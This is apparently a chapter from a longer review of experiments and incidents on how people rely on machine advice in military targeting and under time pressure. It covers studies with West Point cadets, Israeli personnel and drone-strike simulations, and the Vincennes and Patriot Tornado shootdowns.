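The totals behind the 9.0 and 3.9 per cent figures apparently include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The design implies that 702 people each judged five easier aircraft and received AI advice in four of every nine rounds. That would give 1,560 rounds with advice, right or wrong, which is close to the published 1,592. About half of the advice was wrong, so the rate in those rounds must be roughly double, or 18 per cent for civilians and 8 per cent for cadets. The modelled figures are similar, and they also adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in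 AI. They are the better measure of how often wrong advice misled people. On either measure, cadets were misled less than half as often as civilians.

Kahn and colleagues call the last row of the table "algorithm aversion" and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias. That conclusion is doubtful, because many people who kept their first answer had probably already given the right one. If half of the advice was correct, people kept their first answer in about 90 per cent of the rounds with correct advice. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

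The practice results, in which cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52 per cent, allow a rough correction. If each group's first answers were right as often in the easier rounds as in practice, cadets gave up a right answer in about 10 per cent of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted them, and civilians in about 35 per cent. When the AI correctly contradicted a wrong answer, cadets accepted the correction about 49 per cent of the time and civilians about 20 per cent. On this estimate, cadets used the advice better in both respects. But practice had no time limit, so the true shares of right first answers were probably lower, and the estimate can indicate only the direction of the difference between the groups.

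The cause of the cadets' advantage is also uncertain. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain it, but say they cannot prove it. Background in AI made no significant difference in their model once it controlled for each person's group. West Point also selects its students, and the cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when chatbots had become familiar.

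Cadets paid more attention than civilians to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the survey described it as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were true. But in the experiment the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, so the wording alone made cadets change their answers almost twice as often. Officers who base their trust on test reports therefore need those reports to be accurate.

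### Decisions about killing

Unlike identifying an aircraft in a survey, deciding to strike puts people at risk, even if only in a hypothetical scenario. Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky (2026) studied such decisions in *Black Box Warfare*. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, they found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" instead of the automation bias that critics fear.

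*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), by one of the three researchers, describes the result more fully. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision support system. The difference was greatest when the strike was likely to cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to the abstract, explanations also made them evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

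This is the strongest evidence against the claim that soldiers naturally defer to machines. The sample was large, the participants were military personnel, and the software resembled what a targeting staff might use. Shereshevsky cautions that it is a single study with clear limitations. It also compares trust in a machine with trust in a person, and people can trust both too much. Suppose half of a set of proposed strikes are unsound, and participants approve 80 per cent of the set when an officer proposes it and 70 per cent when a machine does. They trust the machine less than the officer, but still approve many strikes they should refuse. An explanation that closes the gap therefore improves decisions only if it leads people to accept sound recommendations and reject unsound ones. If it only raises approval, people may end up trusting the machine too much.

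Other work also suggests that people resist machines on moral questions. In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, participants received advice on ethical military decisions from a robot or a person, and several of those advised by the robot questioned its moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody reported following the robot blindly, but these reports are weak evidence of how participants behaved, since people who had deferred without thinking would be unlikely to say so. The Australian Army Research Centre has described experiments on whether decision support improves ethical choices in battle. The results supported neither the optimists nor the pessimists, and the researchers suggest that both may be too quick to assume that the software has a large effect.

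The main contrary evidence comes from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), which tested 135 students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online in a simulated drone mission. The researchers first showed participants pictures of children and of damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously. Participants then saw eight aerial pictures of buildings, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol marking it as an enemy or civilian site. One picture reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

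The robot said that it could make mistakes. In fact it disagreed in half of the 12 rounds at random. Students changed their identification in 58 per cent of these disagreements, and the online group in 67 per cent. Their accuracy suffered badly:

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct, all rounds | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answer correct, when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

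A humanlike appearance made little difference. People still changed their minds in 65 per cent of disagreements when the robot was a plain machine that displayed its assessment in a text box.

Deferring to the robot was partly reasonable, because participants could not look at the symbol again and had only an uncertain memory to set against its opinion. They changed their answers mainly when they were unsure. On a scale from 0 to 100, initial confidence averaged 49 among students who changed their answer and 66 among those who did not. Nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right, and the number of disagreements gave little warning that the robot might be unreliable. If a student is right 72 per cent of the time and a good robot 90 per cent, they will disagree in about four of 12 rounds, and six disagreements would not be unusual. The experiment shows how readily people defer when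 they cannot check, but it does not show that they ignore evidence in front of them.

Participants were less likely to abandon an answer of "civilians" than an answer of "enemies", a finding consistent with the Israeli study. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist unreliable advice to cause harm more than unreliable advice to hold back.

### Why the results differ

The four main military experiments measured different things under the same two names.

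| Experiment | Participants | Could they check the advice? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | In part, from a picture with hidden features | Whether people changed their answer, right or wrong |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Yes, in the rounds analysed | Whether people gave up a right answer |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Better when they had more detail | Whether people approved a strike, by source of advice |
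| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 students and online adults | No, only by memory | Whether people changed their answer when a robot disagreed |

Differences in people's ability to check the advice explain much of the conflict. Wrong advice misled civilians in 18 per cent of rounds where the picture could settle the question, while people who had only their memory to rely on yielded in about 60 per cent or more of disagreements. These rates are not strictly comparable, because the first includes people who had already made the same mistake as the AI. But the gap is wide, and it fits the finding that people rely more on a machine when checking its answer takes a lot of work.

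The experiments were also short. Participants judged 10 aircraft or 12 buildings, or considered strikes in a survey, and had no long experience of a machine that was nearly always right. A targeting analyst may see hundreds of recommendations per shift for months. The early flight-simulator studies suggest that steady reliability makes people stop checking, and the artillery targeter in Katrina Manson's account was sceptical of Maven before he began to click "accept" repeatedly. An officer could therefore behave like the Israeli participants in her first week and quite differently by her tenth, but no study has followed military reviewers long enough to test this.

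Both experiments on killing drew participants' attention to the possible harm. The Israeli researchers varied the expected civilian harm, and Holbrook and colleagues reminded people that children might die. A real screen may show harm just as plainly, but a person who sees an estimate beside every target may stop reacting to it. Routine could also make people check more carefully, because experienced analysts learn which estimates to doubt.

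Participants in all these studies could refuse without penalty, and they had no superior waiting for a list and no daily minimum of targets to reach. A soldier who privately distrusts the software may still approve its targets if that is what the unit expects. *Black Box Warfare* therefore provides some evidence of what personnel would choose when left alone, but not of what they will do under orders. If Israeli officers did approve machine-generated targets in Gaza with little scrutiny, that would be consistent with the experiment and would suggest that they did so more because of their orders than because of a natural faith in machines.

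None of the four experiments focused on time pressure. The aircraft test gave people ten seconds in the easier rounds and seven in the harder ones, but the harder pictures also hid more of the aircraft. People changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and the effect of the shorter time limit can't be separated from that of the harder pictures. Holbrook and colleagues showed their pictures quickly but let participants take as long as they liked to decide. The published summary of *Black Box Warfare* reports the effects of the source of advice, the expected collateral damage and the explanations, but mentions no time limit.

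## What time pressure does to people who receive machine advice

People make more mistakes when they have to answer quickly, whether or not a machine advises them. If the machine's advice is right, following it saves time and prevents a mistake, but if it is wrong, a hurried person has less time to find out. In most experiments that gave people machine advice and varied how long they had to look or decide, hurried people relied on the machine more. There is weaker evidence that they also missed more of the machine's errors.

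### The trade between speed and accuracy

Psychologists call the loss of accuracy under haste the *speed-accuracy trade-off*. How much accuracy a person loses depends partly on how much time they had to begin with. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Accuracy was about 60 per cent, a little better than guessing, for people who saw the pictures for a fifth of a second. It was nearly 90 per cent for those who had two seconds, and about the same for those with no time limit. In another experiment, though, novices and professional face examiners did worse with two seconds than with 30. The point at which extra time stops helping evidently varies from task to task.

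*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, lists the responses to time pressure that earlier research mentions most often: working faster, concentrating on the information that seems most important, and ignoring some information. An analyst reviewing a truck labelled "rocket launcher" might play the video at double speed, study the truck but not the farmhouse beside it, or never open the second report. Skipping the report removes a whole check, whereas playing the video faster makes every detail a little easier to miss. Hurried people also tend to stick to a method they already know, even when another would work better.

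### A model of a hurried decision

The *drift-diffusion model*, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, describes how people choose quickly between two answers. In the model, a person keeps a running total of small pieces of evidence. Evidence for the right answer raises the total, and misleading evidence lowers it. The person gives the right answer if the total reaches an upper limit, +a, before a lower limit, −a, and the wrong answer if it reaches the lower limit first. The total rises at an average rate v, which is higher when the evidence is clearer.

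Time pressure lowers a, so the person answers on less evidence. Advice moves the point z from which the total starts. Right advice moves it above zero and wrong advice moves it below. If the random noise in the evidence has a standard size of 1, the probability of a right answer is:

*P(right) = (1 − e^(−2v(z + a))) ÷ (1 − e^(−4va))*

With v = 1 and advice that moves the starting point by 0.3, the formula gives these error rates:

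| | Unhurried (a = 1) | Hurried (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No advice (z = 0) | 12% | 27% |
| Right advice (z = 0.3) | 6% | 8% |
| Wrong advice (z = −0.3) | 23% | 62% |

Without advice, halving a, the distance to the limit, shortens the average decision by about 70 per cent and more than doubles the errors. Haste also makes right advice more useful and wrong advice more harmful. In every 100 decisions, right advice prevents about 6 errors for unhurried people and 19 for hurried ones, while wrong advice adds 11 and 35 respectively. Advice has more effect on hurried people because the shift of 0.3 it causes covers 60 per cent of the distance to the limit when a is 0.5, compared with 30 per cent when a is 1.

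In the model, unhurried people make about 12 errors in 100 decisions without an aid, and hurried people make about 27. An aid that is right nine times in ten reduces these to about 7 and 13, while one that is right only half the time raises them to about 14 and 35. Time pressure therefore increases both the benefit of a good aid and the harm of a poor one. With these settings, an aid has to be right about 65 per cent of the time to do more good than harm, whether or not people are hurried.

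Even with the good aid, hurried people make more errors than unhurried people. That could change if pressure made them give the advice more weight. In the extreme case, the starting point is already at the limit, so the person adopts the machine's answer without looking at any evidence. With an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time, this person makes 5 errors in 100. An unhurried person who gives the same advice the moderate weight used in the table makes almost 7. Approval without checking can therefore be more accurate than a real decision if the machine is much better than the person, although the person then catches none of the machine's errors.

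These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured v, a and z for targeting analysts. Ratcliff's model is also meant for quick judgements from evidence already in front of the person. If the decisive report is not on the screen, v is zero, and looking longer adds only noise.

### Relying on the machine

An experiment with simulated drones fits the model well. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked people to detect targets with the help of software, and varied the software's reliability and the time available. People under time pressure depended on the software more, which improved their overall results when it was highly reliable and made them worse when it was not.

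*Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) offers one explanation, that demanding conditions leave people with fewer mental resources for deciding whether to trust a machine, so they go by intuition. But hurried people may also follow advice more often simply because they make more mistakes, which gives a good machine more chances to correct them.

A face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues helps separate these explanations. They showed 129 adults in the United States 78 pairs of faces online and asked whether each pair showed one person or two. The faces disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer. The system was right for 72 of the 78 pairs, or 92.3 per cent, and the researchers told participants this in advance. The table shows the results,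 with the figures for first answers calculated from the averages that Hua and colleagues published.

| Time to look | First answer right | Final answer right | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

The system helped most when people had the least time. It raised their accuracy by about 15 percentage points when they had two seconds to look, compared with 12 when they had ten. With two seconds, they also changed their answers about a fifth more often. But their first answers were also wrong about 15 per cent more often, which can account for most of the extra changes, as Hua and colleagues acknowledge. Participants may have been only slightly more willing to accept the system's answer when it disagreed with theirs.

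Time pressure might also make people more likely to follow machine advice by lowering their confidence. In the face experiment, people changed their answer to match a correct system in 30 per cent of cases where they had called their first answer a guess, and in 7 per cent of cases where they had called it definite. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, people looked up answers to clinical questions without machine advice, and reducing the pressure from high to low raised their confidence by 46 per cent. However, participants in the face experiment were about equally confident at all three viewing times, so low confidence does not explain why they changed more answers under pressure.

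In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Laboratories use this figure to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. The experts first worked alone. Two weeks later, they saw the same images with an AI's estimate beside them. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

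Rosbach and colleagues measured experts' reliance on the AI on a scale from 0 to 1. An expert who first estimated 20 per cent, saw the AI's estimate of 40 and settled on 30 would score 0.5. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The difference was statistically significant but small. In this example, it would move the final estimate from 29.6 to 30.8 per cent.

Part of the difference may not reflect reliance on the AI. The scale ignores the direction of a change, so an expert who moved away from the AI's estimate of 40, from 20 to 10, would still score 0.25. People's estimates probably vary more from one occasion to the next when they have only ten seconds, which would raise the score even if the AI had no influence. In a second analysis that took direction into account, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.41 in the final answer without the countdown and 0.48 with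 it, but Rosbach and colleagues did not test the difference between these weights.

The experiment by Boussemart and colleagues is closer to military planning. Sixteen people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had five minutes to match cruise missiles to missions. They could do this by hand or have software produce a plan that met all the fixed requirements but was usually not the best one. Each person completed two scenarios, and in one of them new orders reversed the missions' priorities with 90 seconds left. The odds that people used the software were about twice as high in that scenario.

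Boussemart and colleagues attribute this to time pressure, because use of the software did not differ significantly before the new orders arrived. But the orders also required people to revise their plan, which gave them another reason to use the software. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used it but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Time pressure can also keep people from using a machine that would help them. The person who did best under pressure let the software make a plan and then reassigned a pair of missiles.

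In one experiment, time pressure did not increase reliance on machine advice. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. One group had five seconds per bag and the other had ten. In half the trials, participants first saw a recommendation that was right 85 per cent of the time. Participants could uncover only a small part of the image at a time by moving the mouse, which let the researchers measure how much of it each person searched.

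People given ten seconds were right 90.4 per cent of the time, compared with 83.7 per cent for people given five. The aid did not significantly change this difference. When a bag contained no weapon, people with the aid stopped searching earlier than people without it, but time pressure did not strengthen this effect. People had little reason to depend on the aid, because they were right in 88.3 per cent of cases without it and 86.3 per cent with it.

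### Catching the machine's errors

Relying more on a machine does no harm if people still reject its mistakes. But Hua and colleagues expected people with less time to accept more wrong answers from the facial recognition system. When the system was wrong, people gave up some answers that had been right, so their final answers were less accurate than their first ones. Accuracy on these pairs fell by 44 per cent of its initial value when people had two seconds to look, 45 per cent when they had five, and 31 per cent when they had ten, but these differences were not statistically significant.

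The experiment could easily have missed a real effect, because each person saw only two wrong answers from the system at each viewing time. This problem is hard to avoid when the system is accurate. To show each person 20 wrong answers, the researchers would have needed 260 pairs of faces per viewing time with this system, or 2,000 with one that is right 99 per cent of the time.

By a rough estimate from the published counts, participants were only slightly more likely to accept the system's advice when it correctly contradicted them than when it wrongly did. They changed their answer about half the time in the first case and about two times in five in the second. One reason is that the researchers had put the system's errors on pairs of faces that were difficult for the real algorithm, and these may well have been difficult for people too. Another is that the faces had disappeared by the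 time the advice arrived, so participants could compare it only with their memory.

The experiment limited how well participants could form their own view, but they could take as long as they liked to think about the advice and answer. A reviewer who gets a target label first and then has a few seconds to look at the video has a different problem, and may look mainly for features that fit the label.

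Rosbach and colleagues counted how often experts who had been right on their own changed to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. An answer counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25 per cent, the level of tumour cells that one kind of genetic test requires. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7 per cent, with 19 among the 280 estimates made with a countdown and 19 among the 280 made without one. The experts also corrected 29 of their errors after seeing a correct estimate from the AI.

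The 7 per cent includes estimates for which the AI was right, so the rate must have been higher when it was wrong. Some of the 38 answers might also have changed without the AI, because people do not estimate the same image identically two weeks apart. A group that repeated the task without advice would have shown how many answers change anyway.

Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it may have made them larger. The final estimates missed the true value by an average of 19.4 percentage points in the 19 cases without a countdown and 27.8 points in the 19 cases with one. Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference statistically, and it could well be due to chance because there were so few cases and the errors varied so much.

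The size of an error matters when the machine's output is an estimate, such as the number of people in a building. If 20 people are inside and hurried staff accept a figure of five instead of 15, a commander may approve an attack that would otherwise have seemed excessive. A label, such as one identifying a truck as a launcher, is either right or wrong, so time pressure can't make the error larger.

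In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft asked people to choose the best uninhabited vehicle for each mission by accepting or rejecting software's advice, with either 12 or 25 seconds to decide. With 12 seconds, people judged the advice less accurately and found the work more demanding. A more transparent display improved their accuracy but did not make up for the effect of the shorter time limit. This suggests that people also need time to use the information meant to help them check.

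This result is more direct evidence that haste weakens checking, because people judged the recommendation itself. But accuracy in this task can fall either because people accept bad advice or because they reject good advice, so the result does not show that hurried people deferred to the machine more.

In the luggage experiment, time pressure mainly made people miss weapons. Hurried people's accuracy was 9.4 percentage points lower than that of unhurried people for bags with a weapon and 4.0 points lower for harmless bags. This was partly because Rieger and colleagues counted a missing answer as "no threat". The default also matters in a targeting system, because an unanswered recommendation leads to an attack if the person is on the loop, but not if they are in it.

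Time pressure also made people rely more on their expectations. The researchers placed 70 per cent of the weapons in the same quarter of the image. People with five seconds were 4.8 points more accurate when the weapon was there than when it was elsewhere, while people with ten seconds were equally accurate either way. Looking first in the most likely place is a sensible use of limited time, but it would help less against an enemy who knew where reviewers usually looked.

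### Worse than the machine alone

People with a good aid often do worse than the aid alone. In the face experiment, always accepting the system's answer would have led to two errors in every 26 pairs. Participants made five or six, regardless of viewing time. They knew how accurate the system was but still rejected much of its correct advice, and they also accepted some of its errors.

Time pressure can improve people's performance by making them more likely to follow a reliable machine. Tunstall and Rice (2013) report in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* that, in an earlier experiment by Stephen Rice and David Keller, people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under pressure they followed its advice and did as well as the aid or better. "Highly reliable" can mean right 95 per cent of the time, as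 the aid was in a follow-up study, *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task*. Tunstall and Rice found that pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find. People can usually recognise an easy target themselves, so they gain less from following the aid.

A good aid can also offset some of the effects of time pressure. In Rieger and Manzey's experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, people searched for target letters in a simulated medical task. According to a summary by Hua and colleagues, time pressure made people less accurate, but a highly reliable aid reduced this loss of accuracy. People who had the aid also searched less of the image when they were in a hurry, so they may have reached better answers while checking less.

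Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure could stop people from relying too little on highly reliable machines. An armed force could take this further and conclude that its reviewers should work faster, or that it does not need them. The argument is sound if the machine is more accurate than the reviewers, stays that way, and makes errors that are no worse than theirs.

Researchers set the machine's accuracy in laboratory experiments, but in a war it can change without anyone noticing. Suppose software labels 95 per cent of vehicles correctly in tests, but only 60 per cent once the enemy starts using decoys. If reviewers have learned to accept its labels quickly, two in every five labels they approve will now be wrong. Slower reviewers would have rejected some correct labels while the software was accurate, but they would have had a better chance of noticing the change. A comparison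 of average accuracy before the decoys appeared would not show this benefit.

### What could explain the different results

The three experiments reported in the most detail differed in how accurate people were without help, how good the aid was, and how many of its errors each person saw under time pressure.

| | Hua and colleagues | Rieger and colleagues | Rosbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
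| Participants | General public | Novices | Pathology experts |
| Shortest time | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| People without the aid | 65% right | 88% right | 14 to 15 points off on average |
| Aid | 92% right | 85% right | Very accurate on about half the images |
| Machine errors per hurried person | 2 | 18 | About 5 |

Time pressure depends on how long the task normally takes as well as on the time limit. People with no time limit usually match a pair of faces in five or six seconds, so only the two-second condition left them much too little time. In the luggage experiment, people who had ten seconds took about six and a half seconds to clear a harmless bag correctly, but only about three to find a weapon. A five-second limit was too short for harmless bags but adequate for many that contained weapons. Pathologists routinely estimate tumour cells at a glance, so ten seconds may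 have felt familiar to them. Rieger and colleagues suspect that the earlier drone experiments used much stronger pressure, which may have left people little choice but to follow the aid.

An aid's accuracy matters mainly relative to the user's own. The facial recognition system was far more accurate than its users, so they gained by following it, especially when they were in a hurry. The luggage aid was slightly less accurate than its users. People who sensed this had no reason to follow it more under pressure, and Rieger and colleagues call their behaviour functional. The order of events may also have mattered. In the luggage experiment, people saw the recommendation before the image, while in the face experiment they gave their own answer before seeing the recommendation.

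The number of machine errors limits what each experiment could detect. The luggage experiment is weak evidence about omission errors because the aid missed only two weapons per person, both times near the end of a block of 60 bags. The other 16 of the 18 wrong recommendations each person saw were false alarms.

Experience seems to reduce reliance. Rosbach and colleagues grouped their experts into four levels of experience, and each step up lowered the reliance score by about 0.06. The countdown raised the score by about the same amount. Only two of the experts had less than five years' experience, so the comparison at the lower end is uncertain. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that experienced people may reject good advice, so lower reliance is not always better. In the strike-planning experiment, however, a very experienced US Air Force officer was among those who trusted the software.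 He had used computers to plan flights and considered the software's plan good enough.

### How far these tasks are from targeting

These experiments show that haste makes people less accurate on their own, and that a good aid can make up for part of the loss. They offer weaker evidence that haste makes people accept more of a machine's errors. Rice and colleagues found worse results under time pressure when the aid was unreliable, and Tatasciore and Loft found that people under time pressure made poorer choices about which advice to accept. In the two experiments that counted how often people gave up a right answer for the machine's wrong one, time pressure did not clearly increase the number.

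The tasks also differed from targeting in ways that could make the effect of haste in war either larger or smaller. Participants could usually find everything they needed in a single picture, without having to telephone another unit, trace the origin of a report or wait to see who came out of a house. A tighter deadline made them look less carefully, but a targeting staff under the same pressure might skip whole steps, and the harm could then be much greater than a few percentage points. On the other hand, a trained team with a practised procedure might cope better than strangers doing a new task for half an hour.

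Most of the experiments compared a few seconds with a few seconds more, and even the strike planners had only five minutes. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a ten-minute review catches more errors than a two-minute one, which is the sort of choice a headquarters makes when it sets its staffing. The face-matching results suggest that extra time may help little once people have taken in everything useful in the picture. In that case, more time would help only if reviewers used it to find other evidence.

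The researchers also created time pressure with a countdown or a short display, which resembles the deadlines of missile defence more than the workload of a long target list. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists are usually short of time because they have many cases, not because each case has a time limit. Someone with a long list can spend less time on easy cases and more on hard ones, which a fixed countdown prevents. They can also become tired or begin to treat the cases as routine, which is unlikely over ten images.

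The aids gave simple advice, such as "same person", "threat" or a single number, which people can take in at once. A language model may instead give a page of reasons for striking a truck. Reading the page leaves the reviewer less time for the video, and a hurried reviewer may read only the conclusion. But the page could make the check faster if it identifies the decisive frame of the video. The results for simple advice do not show which effect would be larger.

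## Air defence: decisions in minutes and seconds

Air defence crews have worked with highly automated systems under tight deadlines since the 1980s, and investigators have reconstructed some of their worst mistakes. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser, short of time, overlooked correct flight data in the ship's computer and shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003 two American Patriot crews, also short of time, acted on false computer reports of incoming missiles and destroyed two friendly aircraft.

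### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes destroyed the Airbus with two missiles, killing some 290 people.

The ship carried Aegis, a combat system whose radar tracks many aircraft at once. The system's tapes recorded radar measurements and the buttons pressed by many of the operators. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared these tapes with the crew's testimony. The table follows his timeline, with times in GMT and distances in nautical miles.

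| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft 47 miles away, sending a code that civilian aircraft use | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 4,000 feet, 40 miles | The crew began warning it by radio |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet, 34 miles, same code | The identification supervisor reported a military code, and others repeated "F-14" |
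| 06:51 | 7,000 feet, 29 miles | The captain's air defence adviser told headquarters the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. One officer called out that it might be an airliner, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge this |
| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet, 20 miles | Captain Will Rogers decided not to fire yet |
| 06:53 | 11,230 feet, 16 miles | An operator began to report that the aircraft was descending |
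| 06:54 | 12,950 feet, 10 miles, still climbing | Rogers turned the firing key |

The crew believed the aircraft was an F-14 fighter because of a single signal. A warship can send a radio query to an aircraft, whose transponder answers with a code. The identification supervisor selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas, but the device he used for queries did not follow it. He had to move its listening area by hand, and he left it near the airport for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The supervisor thought the answer came from the airliner.

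The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the operator who made them had a readout showing a climb. Fogarty suggested that he might have mistaken range, which falls as an aircraft approaches, for altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the operator was sure he was watching an attack, he may have unconsciously altered the data to fit it. He also feared that the gunboats were distracting his superiors from the aircraft, so he repeated his warnings whenever the crowded voice circuit was free, and was shouting by the end.

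Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he learned of a possible threat. He spent most of that time on the gunboats, which he considered more dangerous. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks. General George Crist, who headed Central Command and reviewed the inquiry, put the captain's real decision time at under a minute. The false reports of a descent began 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire.

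Much of the other evidence for an attack was weak. The aircraft did not answer the warnings, but its pilot was probably too busy after take-off to listen to the distress frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they addressed. Rogers was also suspicious because the aircraft was about three miles from the centre of its air corridor. The corridor was 20 miles wide, but the ship's large display showed it as a single line. Recent experience was also misleading. American ships in the area had challenged aircraft 150 times in the previous month, and only two of those challenges were to airliners. Yet more than 1,700 commercial flights crossed the region in a week, so nearly all airliners passed without a challenge.

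The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Two of its crew read the civilian code and concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. Their captain judged it no threat to his ship, partly because its course would not bring it close. The Sides was also not fighting gunboats, so its crew could consider the same data more calmly.

### Could the crew have checked?

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the crew could have checked. Crist wrote that the air defence adviser needed only to glance at the readout on his own console to see that the aircraft was climbing. He thought the adviser's report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, and issued him a letter of censure. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that nobody can double-check every report in battle. He doubted that the correct altitude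 would have changed the decision, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. The Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn on Crowe's recommendation.

The two positions are partly compatible. The crew could not establish who was flying the aircraft, because no friendly aircraft was close enough to look at it. Crowe said Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. But the adviser did have the few seconds needed to check the altitude. Rogers had gained about a minute and a half by waiting while the aircraft flew from 20 miles away to ten. Nobody advising him used that time to compare the reports with the readout.

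Kahn and colleagues, in their paper on West Point cadets, treat the case as algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and that the crew overrode it. The US Department of Defense report does not support this. As Crowe pointed out, nobody had claimed that Aegis could identify an aircraft's type, and the ship's operators had entered the labels. Aegis supplied an altitude, a speed and a code, but no recommendation about what the aircraft was.

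The adviser relied too much on his colleagues, not on a machine, so this was not automation bias either. He testified that he had reacted to reports from people he knew to be reliable and had "no reason to doubt them". Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the system's data.

The design of the equipment still contributed. The large display Rogers was watching could not show altitude in real time, so he would have had to look at a separate readout. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large display, and asked the Navy to study a query device that followed the selected aircraft automatically. Crowe also wanted the display to separate crucial information from the rest. These changes would have made altitude easier to check, but Aegis could not have given Rogers more time. Its long-range radar usually provides early warning, but it had little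 advantage against an aircraft taking off 47 miles away.

### Patriot and the British Tornado

Patriot is a ground-based system that can shoot down both aircraft and missiles. An operator must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode only supervises and can step in if needed. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the US Army came to rely on automatic mode. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of the human causes of the 2003 accidents.

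Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where missiles share the sky with friendly and civilian aircraft. Early studies found the mode's rules too "brittle" for this, meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous cases, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. But the Iraqi Scud missiles of the 1991 Gulf War arrived too fast for people to manage each step, so crews switched to automatic, and the Army considered the result a great success. Hawley says there were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but that the Army became complacent. In 1992 he warned the Army's system and training developers about the automatic mode, without effect.

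Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. The Patriot battery had mistaken the Tornado for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, so the battery's crew had reason to think that they were the target. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its rules for self-defence and that no single cause was to blame.

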